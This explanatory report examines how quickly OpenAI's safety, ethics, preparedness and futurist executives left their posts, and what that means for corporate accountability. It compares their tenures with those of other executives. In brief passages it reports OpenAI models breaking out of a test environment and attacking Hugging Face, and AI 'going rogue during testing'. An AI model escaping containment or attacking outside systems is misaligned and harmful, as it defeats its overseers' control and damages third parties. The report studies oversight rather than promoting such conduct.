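# Corporate accountability for AI safety when safety and ethics executives leave within months

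## What are chief ethics, safety and futurist officers at AI companies?

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, lost its chief futurist, head of safety systems and head of ethics, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. Each held a safety post, meaning a senior position, whatever its title, whose stated task is the safety, ethics or long-term effects of a company's AI. Companies create such posts because the models they sell, programs that learn from huge amounts of data to answer questions or carry out tasks, can also mislead vulnerable users or help criminals break into computer networks. Companies choose the titles themselves and change them often, so an outsider can learn little from a title about what its holder does, and even less about what the holder has the power to stop.

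Technology companies built up this kind of work from the late 2010s. 波波夫 (2026) links the growth to a scandal at Facebook in *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了*, a Tencent Research Institute article whose title means roughly that Silicon Valley's giants have again stopped needing ethicists. In 2018 a whistleblower revealed that an app had harvested data on about 87 million Facebook users, and that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had bought the data to target election advertising. The US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion the next year. In May 2019 Facebook hired Chloé Bakalar, a political theorist who had worked at Princeton, for its Responsible AI team, which was looking for ethicists with academic standing and a practical bent. The article follows one career at one company, so it is stronger evidence of when the change happened than of why.

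The growth was uneven. In 2023 Meta, formerly Facebook, disbanded its separate Responsible AI team, which 波波夫 attributes to the race to improve large models. According to the Financial Times, AI developers have since hired more ethicists and philosophers as their models have become more powerful and more humanlike. OpenAI also added other roles. In December 2025 it advertised for a "head of preparedness" at $555,000 a year plus equity (Fortune, 2025), and in February 2026 it gave Joshua Achiam, a long-serving safety researcher, the new title of chief futurist.

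### Four kinds of post

An ethics lead works on how models should treat people. Bakalar moved to OpenAI in August 2025. A person familiar with her role there told the Financial Times that she dealt mainly with ethical approaches to building models, how people interact with them and the debate over machine consciousness. Such jobs can also involve product design and dealings with regulators. At Meta, Bakalar had led the development of checklists, test data and risk models for product managers and programmers to use before an algorithm went live.

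Meta never published those checklists, but 波波夫 reconstructs how one might work, using an AI careers adviser as the product. The team first sorts the questions users will ask into matters of fact, which have one right answer, and matters of value, which do not, such as whether to turn down a promotion to look after a relative. Next the team writes down the assumptions already in the design (perhaps that more pay and faster promotion make a better career) and considers whose outlook they leave out. Then it writes rules requiring the model to set out the considerations of work, health and family side by side, without telling the user what to do. The details are a guess, but they suggest how a philosopher's question can become an instruction to a programmer.

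The head of safety systems looks after the safeguards on products. OpenAI's job advertisement *Program Manager, Safety* lists the work of its Safety Systems team as evaluations, safeguards, red teaming and deployment decisions. Evaluations are structured tests of how a model behaves, and in red teaming, staff deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Much of the rest is coordination. The program manager gathers views from research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff before a launch and checks that somebody is monitoring or fixing each risk. The team also does its own research, which OpenAI's *Technical Lead, Safety Research* describes as finding more precise ways to build safe behaviour into a model.

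Preparedness is the testing of models for capabilities that could lead to catastrophe, such as skill at cyberattacks or at making biological weapons. In its listing for the head of preparedness, OpenAI described a sequence of tasks:

1. Build threat models, which are worked-out accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm.
2. Design capability evaluations, to find out whether a given model can in fact do the dangerous things in those accounts.
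3. Oversee mitigations, the measures that make the harm less likely, and check that they suit the threat.
4. Interpret the results and see that they "directly inform launch decisions".

Specialists work under the head of preparedness. OpenAI has sought threat modelers with a background in security or national security, and has advertised for a data scientist to build monitoring that catches problems early. The division between preparedness and safety systems is unclear. The head of preparedness sat inside the Safety Systems organisation, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the vacancy, he gave users' mental health and cybersecurity as examples of the harms in question, though mental health looks more like a matter for product safeguards. Altman also warned applicants that it would be "a stressful job".

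A futurist studies the long-term effects of AI on society. *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026), a news story on Joshua Achiam's resignation as OpenAI's chief futurist, contrasts the post with that of a chief scientist, who works on the models themselves. The job mostly produces papers, articles and talks. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, Achiam promised to research how AI might interact with world events, and what it would mean for markets and rivalry between states if a model gives better answers when it has longer to think. An early paper he wrote with colleagues treated the range of plausible futures as itself a danger to international security, because governments that cannot agree on what is coming may miscalculate. His only named collaborator was the physicist Jason Pruet, and *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda,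 2026) noted that nobody outside the company knew whether he would build a team.

OpenAI has continued this kind of work since he left. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) describes a small Strategic Futures team that studies how a free society could protect individual rights once governments no longer depend on human soldiers, officials and taxpayers.

### Who sits above the post

What a safety officer can do depends on the company they work for.

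A company's board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and has final responsibility for how the company conducts its business. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the board. A nonprofit parent is an organisation without owners that controls a company, usually by choosing the company's directors. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and OpenAI (2026) still describes the company as governed by the nonprofit.

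OpenAI's business is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. Such a company can earn profits and sell shares like any other, but its charter names a benefit to the public. Its directors must balance that benefit, and the interests of people the company affects, against the shareholders' financial interests. This lets directors hold back a profitable model for the public's sake, but a head of safety has only the power that the board or chief executive delegates.

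A reporting line is the person or body that a post-holder answers to and that can appoint, overrule or remove them. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk and for AI self-improvement reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain, OpenAI told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026), while Dean Ball, who led Strategic Futures, reported to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon (徐, 2026, *OpenAI权力洗牌*). Who the boss reports to also matters. When the head of safety systems left in July, OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice-president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). If the line runs through the people who build and sell the models, a safety leader who wants to delay a launch has to persuade a boss who may want it to go ahead.

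A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The company sets a threshold before the test so that it does not have to argue about what counts as dangerous when a finished model is waiting for release. In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's skill at cyberattacks had reached what the company called a critical threshold, The Next Web reported. But OpenAI writes the framework itself and can change it, and the job listing for its head of preparedness included revising the framework as one of the duties.

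### Accountability and three tests for it

A person is accountable when they have to explain what they did and why to someone who can impose consequences if the explanation is poor, such as dismissal, a pay cut, a fine or a lawsuit. A press officer explains a company's decisions but is not accountable for them, since nobody will dismiss the press officer because a model turned out to be dangerous.

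Inside a company, the head of safety answers to the chief executive, who answers to the board. The company itself answers to courts and regulators. Three tests show whether a safety post contributes to this accountability.

1. Can the company name who is answerable?
2. Can that person affect a release?
3. Does the duty pass to someone else when the person leaves?

The first test is harder to pass than it looks. After Bakalar left, an OpenAI spokesperson told the Financial Times that AI ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" at the company. Bakalar herself had told a conference that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that no AI developer should rely on one person as its moral centre. This may well be right as advice on how to build a model, but it leaves no identifiable person to question, or for a board to dismiss, after a bad decision. Responsibility for preparedness was clearer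 on paper, since OpenAI advertised for a "directly responsible leader". But OpenAI did not publicly name Jain as the executive whom the leaders in cyber, biology and self-improvement report to until August 2026, and at the time of The Next Web's report it had not said who decided to slow its next model.

On the second test, the preparedness listing describes results that "inform" a launch decision, which someone else may still make. Those results can strongly influence the decision when the chief executive trusts the person who presents them, but outsiders cannot see that trust, and the next person in the post does not inherit it.

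The third test is whether a named successor took over the departed executive's duties, under any title. A company could pass with the old title vacant, but it would fail if it filled the title, even within a week, with someone whose job was narrower. Bakalar was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and had no replacement, according to the person who described her role to the Financial Times. OpenAI responded that several research teams already shared the work. That would keep the work going, but it does not identify anyone who became accountable for it in her place.

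### A ladder of authority

"Can affect a release" can mean anything from writing a memo to stopping a launch. There are five levels of this influence, from weakest to strongest.

1. Advising: the holder offers views, and nobody has to ask for them. OpenAI's chief futurist published papers on how AI might change the world.
2. Being consulted: others have to ask the holder before they decide, and may then decide otherwise. OpenAI's safety review collects the views of legal and policy staff before a launch.
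3. Signing off: a release waits for the holder's approval, though a superior can overrule a refusal. A head of safety systems might have to sign the test report for each model, with the chief executive free to launch anyway.
4. Vetoing: the holder's refusal stands, even against the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of its nonprofit's board, can hold back a model.
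5. Going to the board over the chief executive's head: the holder takes a concern straight to the directors. A head of preparedness might show them alarming test results that the chief executive had decided to ignore.

Signing off and vetoing require a decision right, a written power to approve, delay or stop something. Without the written text, it is hard to place a post on the ladder, and press accounts can disagree about the same person. 吕 wrote that Achiam lost the right to review new products before launch when he became chief futurist, while 徐, citing unnamed analysts, wrote that he no longer had a veto. These are very different powers, and neither article points to a document that gave him either one. Both articles agree that as chief futurist he could only advise. Before February 2026 he had led OpenAI's mission alignment team. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission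 alignment team*, its purpose was to promote the company's stated mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits everyone, which does not sound like a role that included a veto.

Access to the board ranks highest because the directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, but it differs from the other powers because it is only a route to people who can stop a release. A junior researcher with no say over launches could have it too. In October 2026, a week after OpenAI fired them, the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the Safety and Security Committee. They told the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts as they used to. They were giving one side of a dispute over their dismissal. They also had no jobs at OpenAI left to lose, so their letter is weak evidence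 of whether someone still in a safety post could safely do the same.

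## Who held these posts at OpenAI, how long did they stay and what replaced them?

OpenAI has had at least seven senior safety posts since 2023, and most of the people who held them did so for less than a year. Their record can be used to apply the third test of accountability, which is whether a duty passes to a named successor when its holder leaves.

Some holders of these posts resigned and others moved to different jobs at OpenAI, though press accounts tend to describe all these endings as people quitting. A reassignment ends a person's tenure in post (the time they hold one position) even if they stay at the company. A reorganisation changes the team or its reporting line, and may leave the holder with the same title but less to run. Joshua Achiam went through all three in 2026. OpenAI broke up the team he led and gave him a new title in February, and he resigned in July.

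The table gives approximate months where only the month or year of a change is public. The latest arrangements it lists are from July and August 2026.

| Post | Holder | Start | End | Months in post | What became of the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment co-lead | Ilya Sutskever | July 2023 | May 2024, left OpenAI | 10 | OpenAI disbanded the team |
| Superalignment co-lead | Jan Leike | July 2023 | May 2024, resigned | 10 | OpenAI disbanded the team |
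| Head of preparedness | Aleksander Madry | Late 2023 | July 2024, reassigned | About 9 | Passed to Quiñonero Candela |
| Head of preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 | Spring 2025, reassigned | About 8 | OpenAI advertised it in December 2025 |
| Head of preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | 3 February 2026 | July or August 2026, reassigned | 5 to 6 | Separate leaders for each type of risk, under Saachi Jain |
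| Senior adviser for AGI readiness | Miles Brundage | Unclear | October 2024, resigned | Unclear | OpenAI spread the work over other teams |
| Head of safety systems | Lilian Weng | 2023 | 2024, left OpenAI that November | Unclear | Passed to Heidecke |
| Head of safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 | July 2026, left OpenAI | About 24 | Passed to Jain, under a new vice-president |
| Head of safety systems | Saachi Jain | July 2026, as interim | In charge of safety on 18 August 2026 | | |
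| Head of mission alignment | Joshua Achiam | 25 September 2024 | 11 February 2026, reassigned | 16 | OpenAI disbanded the team |
| Chief futurist | Joshua Achiam | 11 February 2026 | 24 July 2026, resigned | 5 | No announced successor; a new team covers similar ground |
| Head of ethics | Chloé Bakalar | August 2025 | Late July 2026, left OpenAI | Just under 12 | No replacement |

Seven of the nine completed tenures of known length were shorter than a year. Some of the people in these posts had been at OpenAI much longer. Achiam spent five months as chief futurist at the end of about nine years there, and Heidecke had been at the company for five years.

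### The posts of 2023 to 2025

Alignment is the work of getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. OpenAI's superalignment team was meant to solve this problem for future systems more capable than the people supervising them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike.

Both left in May 2024. According to The Verge's *OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever is officially leaving*, Sutskever had helped lead the board's short-lived removal of Sam Altman as chief executive the previous November, then changed his mind. Altman announced that Sutskever and OpenAI were "going to part ways". In a friendly message, Sutskever wrote that he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally.

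Leike wrote more bluntly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", which The Verge quoted in part in its headline, *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. The same week, WIRED reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team. According to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, John Schulman, another co-founder, became the alignment lead, but he too had left by August to join Anthropic, a rival started by former OpenAI staff.

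OpenAI responded to such exits in general terms. A spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the company was proud of its record on safe systems, believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk" and agreed that debate about the risks was crucial. None of this contradicts Leike's complaint, which was about priorities inside the company.

Miles Brundage was OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He resigned in October 2024, writing that his research would be "more impactful externally", according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a history of the company. He may have been referring partly to his freedom to publish, since Fortune (2024) counted him among several people at OpenAI who had run into problems over research they wanted to publish.

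OpenAI also dissolved Brundage's team. He said its economic research would go to Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, but did not say where the other staff were going. An outsider can therefore trace only the economic research to a named person.

The head of preparedness changed more often. StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems* reports that OpenAI announced its preparedness team in 2023 under Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor. That December the company published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which, according to Obsolete, covered cybersecurity, persuasion, models acting on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

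In July 2024 OpenAI moved Madry to research on how models reason, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over preparedness. He gave up the post in spring 2025 to work on uses of AI in healthcare. Both men stayed at the company when they left the post, so a count of resignations would miss both changes. OpenAI published a second version of the framework in April 2025, around the time Quiñonero Candela stepped down, and did not announce a new head until February 2026.

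The handover in safety systems went more smoothly at first. Stan reported that Johannes Heidecke succeeded Lilian Weng there in 2024 with the same title. Weng left OpenAI that November. Judging only by the name and title, this handover passed the third test.

### Joshua Achiam and the end of mission alignment

Achiam joined OpenAI as a 25-year-old intern in 2017 and spent most of his time there on safety research. Altman announced him as leader of the new mission alignment team on 25 September 2024, the same day Mira Murati, the chief technical officer, said she was leaving, according to Platformer.

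*OpenAI 2024-2025* calls the mission alignment team the successor to superalignment, but the two did quite different work. Leike's researchers were trying to solve a technical problem, while Achiam's team promoted the company's mission inside and outside OpenAI. Mission alignment replaced superalignment, if at all, only as the team most visibly tied to OpenAI's founding promises.

The team lasted sixteen months. In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded it and moved its seven employees to other roles. According to Data Phoenix, a spokesperson attributed the change to routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company and said the staff were doing similar work, but OpenAI did not disclose their new roles. The work may well have continued, though outsiders could not tell who was now responsible for it.

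Achiam became chief futurist on 11 February, according to *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (2026), a profile in the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, which drew on his LinkedIn page. At the end of February, he publicly described the role as new and experimental.

Achiam announced his resignation in early July, with 24 July as his last day. According to 吕, he gave no specific reason and said he had been thinking about it for a long time. He wrote that the whole world now knew what AI might become, so he could work for the same mission outside a leading laboratory, and he expressed hope for a future of peace and prosperity. The headline of 吕's story refers to a widening rift between commerce and safety at OpenAI, which may be a fair description of the company, but Achiam did not give it as his reason for leaving.

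Some of the subject matter passed to Dean Ball's Strategic Futures team. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said in June he would work there on OpenAI's policy for its most advanced AI and on its internal governance. Achiam announced his departure about three weeks later, so OpenAI had not set up the team in response to his announcement. 智东西 expected the two men to overlap for a short handover.

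Of the exits in July 2026, this one came closest to a succession. However, Ball did not take the futurist title, and his brief includes how OpenAI governs itself, which was not part of the futurist's published job. OpenAI did not say who would replace Achiam or whether the position would continue, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026).

It is also unclear what powers Achiam lost when he moved in February. If 吕 was right that they included reviewing products before launch, the move removed a check on releases.

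Achiam described his job as futurist in May 2026, when he testified for OpenAI in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said he tried to think about the side effects of AI, according to *Achiam started at OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017*, a short report from the trial. He called the job "my best attempt to have us fulfill the mission of OpenAI". Reviewing products did not come up, but because he was talking about the futurist's job, his testimony does not rule out that he had the power to review products before February.

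The better reason for doubt is that Heidecke's Safety Systems organisation ran the evaluations and safeguards for new models. A team of seven tasked with promoting the mission would have been an odd place to put a second review. 吕 mentions in the same passage that OpenAI had moved safety staff from an independent team into its business lines, and may have confused this wider change with the change in Achiam's own position. Achiam may have had informal influence over launches, as a trusted colleague of many years might, but more likely than not he never had a formal power of review.

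### Johannes Heidecke and the merger of safety with research

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst. As head of safety systems, he oversaw work on alignment and on rule-based rewards, a training method that scores a model's answers against written rules. Stan reported that he also oversaw the tests for dangerous capabilities. His two years in the post are the longest tenure in the table.

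On 10 July 2026 WIRED reported that Heidecke had told staff he was leaving. The news followed a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announcing that OpenAI's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been a vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

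*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a blog post on the change, adds that Glaese reported to Chen. The head of safety systems therefore now had two research executives between her and Altman. By Stan's count, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* quoted a statement in which Chen said OpenAI merged the teams because it was training and releasing models faster, and safety staff needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about them. This does not explain why Heidecke left. He may have objected to the new structure, or he may have been ready to leave after five years and told his bosses early enough for them to plan around it. WIRED wrote that his exit "follows" the reorganisation, which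 fits either explanation.

OpenAI kept Heidecke's post, head of safety systems, but changed the reporting line above it. The company filled the post at once with Jain and said it was looking for a permanent successor. Engadget also reported, not quite accurately, that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the role.

By the third test, the duty did pass to a named person. Five weeks later, OpenAI called Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim". It is unclear whether the search was over or OpenAI was only shortening her title.

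### Chloé Bakalar's unannounced exit

Bakalar left OpenAI at the end of July 2026, a little under a year after she joined from Meta, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦理主管Chloé Bakalar悄然离职，在岗不到一年* (2026). The article is a Chinese summary of the Financial Times report, and its headline says she left quietly.

OpenAI did not announce Bakalar's departure. Januschewsky (2026), a consultant on AI compliance, notes in *OpenAI ohne seine Ethikerin* that the public learned of it from the Financial Times on 10 August, when Bakalar's LinkedIn profile still listed the job. Januschewsky found no stated reason for the departure. OpenAI's spokesperson thanked Bakalar for her contribution and defended sharing ethics work among several teams, but did not explain why she left.

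The headline of *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (Kanchwala, 2026) uses the word "resigned", which may be too specific, because the article relied on a report that Bakalar had left. She could have quit, lost her job or agreed with OpenAI that she would go. The public record does not show which happened, and the difference matters for judging how OpenAI treats its ethicists.

Several executives outside safety left in the same weeks. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, who had been on leave for her health; Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer; and Denise Dresser, chief revenue officer for less than a year. OpenAI was preparing for an IPO, and its co-founder Greg Brockman was rebuilding the leadership. One unnamed source told Axios that people saw the exits as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

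That source did not name anyone, so it would be unfair to read the remark as a verdict on Bakalar, Heidecke or Achiam, whom Axios mentioned in the same article. The article does show that a safety leader could have been caught up in a broader change of management. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, also left in July.

### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

Altman announced Dylan Scandinaro as head of preparedness in a post on 3 February 2026, reproduced in VOI's *OpenAI Hires Former Anthropic Employee as Head of Preparedness* (2026). Scandinaro had worked on safety at Anthropic, and Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro wrote that AI carried "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and that there was not much time to do the work.

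Scandinaro was still OpenAI's head of preparedness when Engadget covered Heidecke's exit in July, but The Next Web reported that he had moved to other work by mid-August. He therefore held the post for between five and six and a half months.

His move became public as part of a larger dispute. On 17 August The Next Web relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI had reportedly divided the team's responsibilities by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with one person responsible for biological risk and another for cyber risk. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company said it was streamlining before its IPO.

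The news was more alarming because it came some weeks after OpenAI's own models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. The preparedness team existed to foresee this sort of event. But no evidence has come out either way on whether the incident caused the change.

OpenAI denied the report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the research leaders for each type of risk reported to Jain. The Next Web published the denial above its original article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

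In both accounts, senior staff look after separate types of risk within existing teams, and the work continues. The accounts differ over whether these staff still make up a team. OpenAI says they do, because they share a boss.

OpenAI's own publications partly support its account. A mid-2026 job advertisement for a researcher on AI systems that speed up their own development describes a Preparedness team that measures dangerous capabilities, works on safeguards and coordinates with other staff. The advertisement shows that the name was in use, though OpenAI could have written it before the change. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so somebody was still running the tests a month after the supposed closure. That is good evidence that the framework was still in force, but staff in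 several separate teams could have been applying it.

What happened to the job is clearer than what happened to the team. In December 2025, Altman wanted one head of preparedness to handle cybersecurity, biological capabilities and "the safety of running systems that can self-improve", according to a post quoted in *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness*. The research leaders OpenAI described in August covered the same areas between them. They may already have had those jobs under Scandinaro. But they now reported to someone who was also responsible for the rest of OpenAI's safety work, and OpenAI's reply did not mention a head of preparedness.

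The Financial Times was probably right that something important had ended, though the team itself may have continued, as OpenAI said. The dedicated executive post was gone, and its duties had moved up to Jain and down to her research leaders. OpenAI can name who is answerable, but it did so publicly only after a newspaper reported that the team was gone.

OpenAI's AGI readiness, mission alignment and preparedness teams ran side by side for a time, rather than each replacing the last. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, described the first two as predecessors of preparedness, but preparedness began in 2023, before mission alignment existed. OpenAI broke the teams up at different times, and each time it said that the work was continuing elsewhere.

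### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson held none of the posts in the table, but he explained his exit far more fully than most of the people who did. He had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). In three and a half years at the company, he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In these reports, a company publicly describes how it tested a model and what it found.

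He explained his reasons in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", but that this approach was no longer adequate for models as capable as the ones it was now building. His example was the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices, but he thought the company left too little room for care because it "sprints from one launch to the next". *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants.

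Robinson blamed the culture rather than a missing rule, The News International reported. Leike, who was more senior, had made much the same complaint in 2024. Their agreement is some evidence for the complaint, since they left more than two years apart and did different work, but it comes from two people who had decided to leave.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving the live monitoring of its models. A spokesperson also said the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Only that last assurance addresses Robinson's main complaint, which was about speed, and the spokesperson did not say who at OpenAI decides when a model has become too capable.

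## Is this turnover unusual, and what can an outsider infer from a departure?

The nine completed tenures of known length in OpenAI's safety posts total about 100 months, an average of 11 months each. Senior executives elsewhere typically stay several times as long. The gap is too wide to put down to luck, but it does not prove that OpenAI was overruling its safety staff, since executives leave young, rich and fast-changing companies for many reasons. News coverage is also a skewed sample, because reporters cover exits and seldom write about ethics chiefs who stay for years.

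### How long comparable executives last

The established job closest to head of AI safety is probably chief information security officer (CISO), the executive who protects a company's computers from attack. Both sometimes have to tell colleagues that a product is not ready. The recruitment firm Hitch Partners surveyed more than 625 security leaders, most of them in North America, in late 2025 and early 2026. Its *2026 Global CISO Leadership Report* (2026) gives CISOs' average time in their current job as 44 months at publicly listed companies and 36 months at private ones. At companies with fewer than 500 staff, the average was 28 months, and the firm described the post there as often "under-resourced, under-scoped, and positioned as a checkbox".

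Sophos, a security company, gives a much lower estimate of 18 to 26 months. In the same passage, it argued that small businesses need an alternative to hiring a security chief, so it had a reason to stress how quickly security chiefs leave. Hitch Partners at least describes its sample, and its figures are the better guide.

Chief diversity officers are a useful comparison because companies created many of their posts quickly and under public pressure, much as they did with AI ethics. Fortune (2024) reported that diversity chiefs at the 500 largest American companies had an average tenure of 2.9 years, the shortest of any top executive. The recruitment firm Russell Reynolds Associates found that the average at S&P 500 companies fell from 3.1 years in 2018 to 1.8 in 2021.

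Spencer Stuart (2024), another recruiter, put the average tenure of top executives at 4.9 years. Its study covers chief information officers, who run a company's technology, but its breakdown by role omits chief risk officers, whose work is closer to that of a safety leader. QOSHE's *CEOs Stuck Around In A Tumultuous 2025* (2025) gives the firm's figures for 2025 as 7.6 years for chief executives and 4.7 for the rest of the top team.

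The last column of the table gives a rough yearly turnover rate based on these averages, assuming for simplicity that someone in the role is equally likely to leave at any time.

| Post | Sample | Average time in post so far | Implied share leaving in a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | S&P 500, 2025 | 7.6 years | 12% | QOSHE |
| Other top executives | S&P 500, 2025 | 4.7 years | 19% | QOSHE |
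| Security chief, listed company | Part of a survey of 625+, 2025–26 | 44 months | 24% | Hitch Partners |
| Security chief, private company | Same survey | 36 months | 28% | Hitch Partners |
| Security chief, under 500 staff | Same survey | 28 months | 35% | Hitch Partners |
| Diversity chief | Fortune 500, 2023 | 2.9 years | 29% | Fortune |
| Diversity chief | 262 in the S&P 500, 2021 | 1.8 years | 43% | Russell Reynolds Associates |

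The 43% is probably too high. These averages include people who are still in the job, so they drop when companies create many new posts, as they did for diversity chiefs after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020. Counting exits directly avoids this problem. According to Korn Ferry, 60% of diversity chiefs in the S&P 500 left their positions between 2018 and 2021, which works out at about 26% a year.

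OpenAI's safety posts are also new, but that does not explain its 11-month average tenure, because every holder in the record except Saachi Jain had left the post. The average excludes Miles Brundage and Lilian Weng, whose start dates are unclear, but counting each at two years would raise it only to about 13 months. At the turnover rate of security chiefs in the smallest companies, 100 months of service would produce three or four exits, but OpenAI had nine.

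### OpenAI's other executives in 2026

OpenAI's other managers are also a good comparison for its safety leaders, because both groups work under the same chief executive and in the same rush towards an IPO. Many of those managers left in 2026 too.

*Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026) lists OpenAI's executive departures by month. In April the company lost Bill Peebles, who ran its video app Sora; Kevin Weil, who ran its science programme; and Srinivas Narayanan, a chief technology officer for business products. Barret Zoph, head of enterprise sales, left in June, five months after rejoining. Fidji Simo left in July, and Lightcap announced his exit in August, the same week as Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer. That makes seven senior departures outside safety in five months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical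 Leave* (2026) reported in April that Lightcap was moving from chief operating officer to special projects and that two other top executives were going on leave for their health.

Short tenures were not confined to safety, since Zoph and Dresser each lasted less than a year. But Lightcap, also on the business side, was chief financial officer for four years and chief operating officer for about four more, while nobody in the record held a safety post for longer than about two. Outsiders cannot calculate turnover rates from these lists, because OpenAI does not publish how many executives it has at this level.

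OpenAI's handling of the vacancies differed more clearly. Axios reported that when Dresser left, OpenAI named Dali Rajic, the president of the cybersecurity company Wiz, to replace her. OpenAI named no successor to Bakalar or Achiam. A company about to sell shares can hardly go without a head of sales, which explains some of the difference. The difference still indicates which duties OpenAI thought needed a named owner immediately.

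### Departures at other AI companies

Google's best-known cases were dismissals. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI research team, left in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google's managers wanted it withdrawn or the names of its Google authors removed. Gebru said that Google had fired her, while Jeff Dean, who ran its AI research, told staff that the company had accepted her resignation. Two months later Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had been searching her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential files outside the company. In both cases the reason Google gave did not concern the content of their research, but the dispute over a specific paper makes that reason hard to accept as a full explanation of Gebru's departure.

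More recent turnover at Google has been at the top of its AI business. Demis Hassabis stepped aside as chief executive of Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Dean left at the same time to start a company and took three well-known researchers with him. None of them held a safety post, but their exits show that a laboratory can lose much of its leadership for reasons unrelated to safety. Nolan (2026) blamed commercial setbacks and exhaustion in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*.

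波波夫 writes that ethics review at Meta became a rubber stamp after the company broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023, and that commercial pressure drove Bakalar out. But she stayed for about two more years, so the break-up can hardly have been the immediate cause. She had been at Meta for six years, so a habit of changing jobs probably doesn't explain why she left OpenAI in less than one.

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later OpenAI's second head of preparedness, had helped lead the same Meta team. Companies recruit these people from a small pool, and those who leave one company often join another.

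Anthropic, which presents itself as the more careful company, has also lost safety leaders. Mrinank Sharma, who had led its safeguards research team since the team's launch in 2025, resigned in February 2026. The American Bazaar quoted his letter on how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions". Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes him as writing that the team constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He led the team for about a year at most, as short as the typical tenure at OpenAI. The passages quoted in the two outlets do not identify a decision he had opposed, and he wrote that the world was in peril from a whole series of crises as well as AI.

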